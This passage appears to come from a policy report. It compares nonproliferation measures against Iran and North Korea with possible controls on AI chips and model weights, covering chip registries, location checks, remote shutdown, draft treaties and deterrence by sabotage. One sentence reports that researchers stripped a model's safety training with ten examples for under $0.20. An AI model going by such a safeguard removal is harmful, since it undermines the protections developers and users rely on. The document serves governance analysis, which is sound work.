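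The Tallinn experts do not make law, and few governments have said in detail where the threshold for force lies. Among those that have, Norway thinks digital sabotage of a country's banking system could count as force, and France does not rule out calling an operation force even if it causes no physical damage. Yet the US Treasury can cut a country's banks off from dollar payments with a published order, and hardly anyone calls that force. Whether an act counts as force therefore depends on the method at least as much as on the harm.

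Fast16, the older program that falsified engineers' calculations, is a harder case. It is not known to have damaged any object, so it probably was not a use of force. It might still have been unlawful intervention, but the 1986 judgment defines that as coercion over matters a state may decide freely, and Iran had promised in the NPT not to build nuclear weapons.

### Firm ground and weak ground

| Measure | Legal footing | Main reason |
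|---|---|---|
| Publishing evidence of sanctions breaches | Firm | No general rule forbids it |
| Refusing nuclear exports; banning oil imports | Firm | A state can stop its own trade unless a treaty forbids it |
| Searching cargo in port | Firm, with a suitable national law | The port state has authority there |
| Blocking payments in New York | Mostly firm | Territory; central bank money is the doubtful part |
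| Closing a foreign bank's American accounts | Fairly firm | Washington controls access to its own banks |
| Controlling foreign-made chips | Disputed | No settled rule gives authority over goods because of the technology behind them |
| Punishing foreigners for deals with no American link | Weak | No territory or nationality, and only remote effects |
| Boarding a foreign ship without its flag state's consent | Weak in peacetime | Carrying weapons parts is not a recognised ground |
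| Wrecking centrifuges with code | Very weak | Force without an armed attack or Council approval |

The legal status of the chip controls is the most likely to change, because customary law depends on what states do and which claims they protest. Taiwan and the Netherlands have mostly cooperated with the American rules. China protested them, then wrote its own version for rare earths, which is now suspended. If China ends the suspension, the United States will find it hard to object without undermining its own rules.

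## Which measures have counterparts for AI compute and models

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, but researchers have drafted such treaties, borrowing heavily from nuclear nonproliferation. If one came into force and a member secretly trained a forbidden model, a veto could keep the Security Council from acting. The other members would then want to know which of the measures that governments have tried on Iran and North Korea would work again.

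Which nonproliferation measures have counterparts for AI depends largely on whether the aim is to control compute or models. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. A trained model is a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it.

### Uranium, chips and weights

New chips look easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an advanced AI chip have only one to three, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024). Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks an embargo would need active help from only five governments: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

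Chips that somebody has already bought are harder to find than uranium. Inspectors can pick up traces of uranium years after a state has cleared a site, which is how the IAEA's case against Iran began. Chips leave no such traces, but they use electricity and give off heat, so larger data centres are easier to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think a country could hardly hide a data centre equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one equivalent to 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

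Finding a data center is not enough to determine what it is used for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

A small data centre may also be enough to break the rules. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, which they estimate would take 16 H100s two years. A cluster of 1,000 would need

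2 years × 16 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 12 days.

A state could therefore break that limit in under two weeks with a data centre that foreign intelligence might miss. The same cluster would need more than three years for a run a hundred times larger, the scale at which the abandoned American control on model weights would have applied. Secret training is much more practical if medium-sized models are dangerous than if only the very largest are.

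Unlike enriched uranium, model weights can be copied without reducing the owner's supply. A navy could in principle seize a shipment of uranium from Iran, but nobody can recall a model after its developer has published it. According to Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free software let people run small ones on home computers. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, doubts that any one country's restrictions could contain public models. He also cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20.

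Keeping model weights secret is hard too. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. At that level a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the best foreign intelligence services.

Chip controls still help after a model is stolen, because the thief needs chips to run it. A state with 1,000 chips can run far fewer copies than a state with a million. But even with a few copies, the smaller state can do harm, for instance if the model is good at designing pathogens, and it can pass the model on to others.

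### A suppliers' group for chips

The United States and several allies already use national laws to block sales of certain chips and chipmaking machines to China, but they have no common body that certifies buyers. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group for arms and dual-use goods, covers some chips, but it decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block decisions.

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would give the allied controls a purpose that other countries could accept. Article III of the NPT makes safeguards a condition for buying certain nuclear goods. In the same way, members of the agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to be following its safety rules. A country that failed the test could come back into compliance and start buying again. He would build the system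 in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique number, and a registry records its owner from factory to scrapheap. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers keep a paper trail and auditors make random checks. If a chip disappears, the last company to have signed for it is responsible.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chip, such as a way to check its location.
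4. Members stop selling to countries that do not take part in the agency.

These rules would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so they would hardly affect phone makers or hospitals. Belfield expects members to enforce the rules partly out of self-interest, because a government that regulates its own AI companies will not want them to lose business to a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules.

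Belfield considers several objections. The agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chips, but so do the present controls. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but had no regime for the most advanced AI when he wrote, might resent a rule others had made for them, as many states resent the NPT. China might see the agreement as one more hostile act. Belfield answers that the existing controls gave China no way to regain access to chips, while the agreement would. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2024, because the United States has since licensed some powerful chips for China in return for a share of the revenue, without asking China to accept any AI safety rules. China has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for chips it may be able to buy anyway.

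A related plan, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", adds an incentive to join. According to Hatz's 2025 review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the plan's members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and withhold key supplies from outsiders. The NPT made a similar offer of peaceful nuclear technology, and the complaints at the Nuclear Suppliers Group show how resentful poorer members become when they feel the suppliers have not kept their side of the bargain.

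### How slowly a chip cut-off works

Suppose the members stop selling chips to the offender. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), found that the performance of leading AI clusters had grown about 2.5 times a year. If the offender starts level with the leader and its stock stays frozen, then after *t* years it has

1 ÷ 2.5ᵗ

of the leader's computing power. That is 40% after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three. Measured against a competitor this is a severe penalty, but the offender still has every chip it started with.

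An offender under embargo can also do more each year with the chips it already has. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three a year. Suppose a dangerous model would take nine times as many operations as the offender can run today. If new chips still multiplied its computing power by 2.5 a year, its effective capacity would grow 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times a year, and it would reach that model in about 13 months. With no new chips, its effective capacity would grow threefold a year and it would take two years, so the embargo would delay it by 11 months.

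That calculation assumes the offender can keep finding or copying better algorithms, and it leaves out chips that break down. A larger flaw in the 16% figure is that it assumes everyone else keeps training ever larger models. Members that obey an agreement limiting AI development would not be doing that, so an offender with a frozen stock of chips could overtake them without buying more.

An embargo therefore has to come early, before a state has enough chips to do what the agreement forbids. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members could sell one another chips fairly freely, but sales of chipmaking machines would need unanimous approval from the governing council, because a country could build factories as a member and then leave. The council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips, so that nobody builds up a reserve.

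Rented computing power is the closest match to dollar banking, because a provider can cut off a customer within hours. Ansari judges that providers can do this now, and they already suspend customers for other reasons. Suspension does not affect chips that a government owns, and a suspended customer can look for another provider in a country that does not cooperate.

### Finding diverted chips and switching them off

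Customs officers can seize smuggled chips in port, as they do centrifuge parts, if national law allows it. They need a tip, and a few valuable chips are easy to hide in ordinary freight. Engineers have proposed checking a chip's location by querying the chip itself, which navies could never do with vacuum pumps.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in four milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km. A slow answer proves much less, since the network may be congested. According to Ansari, one study estimated that a software version with a few dozen servers around the world would cost under $1 million over several years. He thinks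 this version could be ready soon, while hardware that resists serious tampering needs more research.

The check can show that a chip is missing but not where it went. If the owner disconnects the chip from the internet, the server gets no reply. That may be enough to start an investigation of the last registered owner, but customs officers still won't know which container to search.

Remote shutdown would remove the main weakness of a chip embargo, which is that the offender can keep using the chips it already has. Each chip would need a new digital licence periodically, and would slow down or stop without one. In one design, it would slow to 1% of its normal speed.

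No such system exists for AI chips. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these features, and four more years to spread them widely. The political problems may be harder than the engineering, because a government that buys chips with a foreign off-switch gives another country the power to shut down chips that its hospitals, banks and armed forces rely on. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could each install switches in the other's data centres. This would be fairer, but the switches would be a very attractive target for each country's hackers.

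### Checks on firms, customers and countries

The United States already blacklists companies that buy AI chips for forbidden users, but a small trading company can reopen under a new name, as Iran's suppliers do. An AI developer is easier to sanction than a trading company because it has well-known staff, investors and customers. But blacklisting a developer would not take away models it had already trained.

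Checks by cloud companies look more promising. The companies would verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the computing power for, much as banks must. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, based partly on rules against money laundering, that would track chips and users and let regulators fine data centres or seize illicit chips. In 2023, the Biden administration ordered American cloud companies to identify foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, although American export rules have since restored some checks on who uses exported chips remotely.

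A bank sees a name and an amount, but a cloud company can also see how hard its chips are working and how much data passes between them. Ansari reports that software using such signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who were trying to evade detection. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, as a money launderer divides a deposit among several banks, so that each provider sees only a modest order.

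*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries' AI regulation rather than individual companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The plan draws on FATF, which also assesses countries and leaves the penalties to others.

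Certification would suit small and medium-sized countries that want foreign business, but the import ban would be difficult to apply. A customs officer can measure the uranium in a drum but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car door. Certification could also repeat FATF's experience, in which many countries passed the laws it wanted but few showed that they could enforce them. Certifiers would also find it much harder to fail the United States or China than to fail Iraq.

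### Publishing evidence without the Council

A monitoring team like the one on North Korea would be the easiest measure to copy. No such team exists for AI, but any group of governments could start one now, without new technology. It could report on front companies, hidden data centres and cloud providers that don't check who their customers are.

A similar team for AI would have less physical evidence than the North Korea team, which can photograph a ship or pick up a missile fragment. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a follow-up to the draft agreement, Scher (2026) thinks that secret AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, since chips and data centres are the only inputs with much physical presence. He cites Barnett's analysis of the technical advances behind two well-known models, which found that researchers had developed about half of the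 advances with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips, an amount of hardware that fits in a cupboard.

People may be easier to find than machines. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the most capable AI. He would interview them, and protect and perhaps pay informants. An American programme for reporting financial fraud gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement would also offer informants and their families asylum. Informants might well work better than satellites, because researchers who think a project could kill everyone have a personal reason to report it. Informants will matter less as AI systems take over the research, because asylum can't protect an AI system that its owner can copy and delete.

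### A draft agreement with two vetoes

The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement from November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe that superintelligence, AI far better than humans at all mental work, would probably lead to human extinction if companies built it with present methods. Their agreement would stop its development, possibly for decades.

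Members would need approval for training runs above 10²² operations and could not do any above 10²⁴. They would move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. They would also restrict research into better training methods, because these let people achieve more with fewer chips. Outsiders could not normally buy AI chips or the machines to make them.

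These limits are very tight. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum. Governments that consider extinction unlikely would see no reason to accept the limits, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other countries might join later. If one member suspected another, events would move quickly:

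1. The accused government acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. If the explanation fails, the Council can order an inspection, and the accused must admit inspectors within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, members may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres.

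The steps resemble what happened to Iran between 2006 and 2025, but Scher and colleagues want them in writing so that everyone knows what to expect. A government that attacks a data centre would have to announce its reasons and say what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender its large chip clusters first. The NPT imposed no such condition on North Korea for its reactor.

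The Council has the same weakness as the UN Security Council. Its decisions need consensus, so the United States could block an inspection of an American company, and China could block an inspection of a Chinese one. Scher and colleagues partly get around this by letting any member take Protective Actions on credible evidence, without a vote. The Council would review an attack afterwards, but presumably either country could veto a finding against itself. So in a dispute between the two countries, the agreement offers few options between a complaint and an attack.

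The draft's legal case is also weak when the target is not a member. It relies on self-defence, but a model that somebody might finish next year is an even less certain threat than a bomb that Iran might build. Members can waive their own right to retaliate, but not a non-member's.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang give sabotage a larger role in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a country close to superintelligence might soon be able to dominate its rivals, so the rivals would wreck its project first. If every government expects this, they argue, none will attempt such a project. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

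Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that rivals would start with spying and then secretly degrade training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack the power supply or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. This requires no treaty, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already roughly in this position.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in when a country must act. A country that suffers a nuclear attack knows about it and can then retaliate. Under MAIM, a rival has to strike before the project succeeds, so it must know how close the project is. Satellites can show a data centre's size and cooling equipment but not what its chips are computing. A government that underestimates its rival's progress acts too late, and one that overestimates it may bomb a data centre doing ordinary commercial work.

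Supporters reply that spies and hackers can learn a lot from AI companies, which employ thousands of people and have poor security. They can also point out that the last stage of such a project would probably need large amounts of computing power. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale, where others are more likely to notice. This is a fair reply for the largest projects, but a weak one if a breakthrough lets a smaller project catch up.

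Escalation is the more serious worry. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be an act of war whatever its purpose. Hendrycks and his co-authors would reduce the danger by having governments agree in advance on the steps of escalation and by building large data centres away from cities. But each government also has good reason to protect its data centres. Hatz describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues (2022) for rival AI powers to coexist by threatening retaliation against anyone who attacks their essential AI infrastructure. If credible, those threats would deprive MAIM of the credible threat of attack on which it depends.

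Sabotage is also hard to attribute. A company whose training run keeps failing may blame its own software, as Iranian engineers blamed bad parts, and an attack can't deter anyone if it goes unnoticed. If the company does suspect an attack, it may suspect the wrong country, and a third state could exploit that. The saboteur can solve this by privately claiming responsibility, but that gives up the deniability that made a secret attack attractive.

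Even a successful attack on a data centre might only delay an AI project. Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, so they can resume elsewhere if a copy survives and they have enough chips left. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore works best against a project that depends on one enormous data centre, and it gives governments a reason to spread their chips across several sites.

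### What exists and what is missing

| Measure | For compute | For models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply denial | Exists as national controls; a treaty version is a proposal | Lacking since the US dropped its control on weights | Buyers keep the chips they have; published weights stay public |
| Interdiction | Customs seizures exist; location checks are nearly ready | Lacking | A disconnected chip cannot answer; a download passes through no port |
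| Blacklisting | Exists | Partial: governments can list a developer but not recall its model | Front companies reopen under new names |
| Cutting off a service | Cloud suspension exists; remote shutdown needs years of work | Possible if the model runs only on its developer's servers | Owned chips and downloaded models escape |
| Customer checks | Partly in force | Developers can screen users of models they host | Customers split their orders |
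| Certifying countries | Proposed | Proposed | Hard to apply to a great power |
| Coalition reporting | Lacking, but governments could start now | Lacking | Small projects leave little evidence |
| Sabotage | Possible; MAIM would use it as a deterrent | Weak, because developers keep copies | Escalation between nuclear powers |

Most of the missing counterparts are in the column for models. Governments can protect model weights before they leak and limit the chips that run them, but there is no nuclear precedent for handling a dangerous file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

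### When the offender is a great power

Iran, North Korea and Libya were much weaker than the countries that punished them, needed foreign suppliers, and had no veto on the Security Council. In AI, the most likely offenders are the strongest states. According to figures from Pilz and colleagues, cited by Gomes, the United States has roughly three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China has about 15%. Both countries have vetoes, and both control supplies that others need, the United States in chip design and dollars and China in rare earths.

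The measures would work well if the United States and China agreed to use them against others. A third country that wanted to train a forbidden model would need chips that the United States and its allies control, and China could refuse to supply alternatives. Scher and colleagues expect such a coalition to be strong enough to bring in or suppress every other developer. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both paused without wider enforcement.

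Chip controls can slow China down if it breaks an agreement, but China can retaliate, as it did by restricting rare earth exports in 2025. Other countries have hardly any comparable measures to use against the United States. In theory, the Dutch government could stop ASML from supplying machines for American chip factories, and Taiwan could refuse to ship chips to American companies, but both governments rely on American protection, so neither is likely to try. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore have to rest on what each could do to the other directly, and on whether each still wanted the treaty.

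The nuclear record gives some idea of when rivals want an agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. According to Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), as reported by Hatz, the Soviet Union refused because the plan looked like a way to preserve American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. By that reasoning, the United States and China will not agree on AI until each feels vulnerable and sees that restraint would benefit both.

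### Whether rivalry is using up the controls

The United States is already using its control over chips to stay ahead of China, which could make an agreement easier or harder to reach.

Belfield argues that export controls help prepare for an agreement. They give governments a reason to count chips, write control lists, train customs officers and catch smugglers. An agreement would need all of that, and it would be much harder to start from nothing in a crisis. Tighter controls also keep the most advanced production among a few allies for longer, which preserves the option of making access to chips conditional on safety rules. Ansari thinks hardware controls are practical only while chipmaking is so concentrated, and that this concentration may last no longer than the years it would take to develop and spread the necessary features.

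But the controls have also given Chinese chipmakers customers and money. The Dutch and American governments cannot shut down a factory that China builds without foreign machines, and inspectors could enter it only with Beijing's consent. Scher and colleagues already treat China's own chip production as an exception to their claim that the supply chain is easy to watch.

The damage to trust may matter more. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American politicians proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Whether or not the regulator believed it did, location checks had come to be seen in China as an American spying tool, though an international agency might one day want them in every chip.

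The US chip controls also set no condition that China could meet to end them. Iran, by contrast, knew in 2015 which centrifuges it had to remove to get sanctions lifted. The United States has tightened and loosened its controls for military, commercial and diplomatic reasons, and it has never told China what AI safety measures would lead it to lift them. A penalty that comes and goes regardless of behaviour encourages its target to find new suppliers, which China was already doing.

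Using the controls for rivalry probably makes them less useful for an agreement, but leaving them unused would not have kept them useful for long, because China was already building up its own chip industry. The United States could limit the harm by stating which restrictions it would lift in return for what kind of inspection. China would still have to believe the offer, which is harder after the United States withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018.
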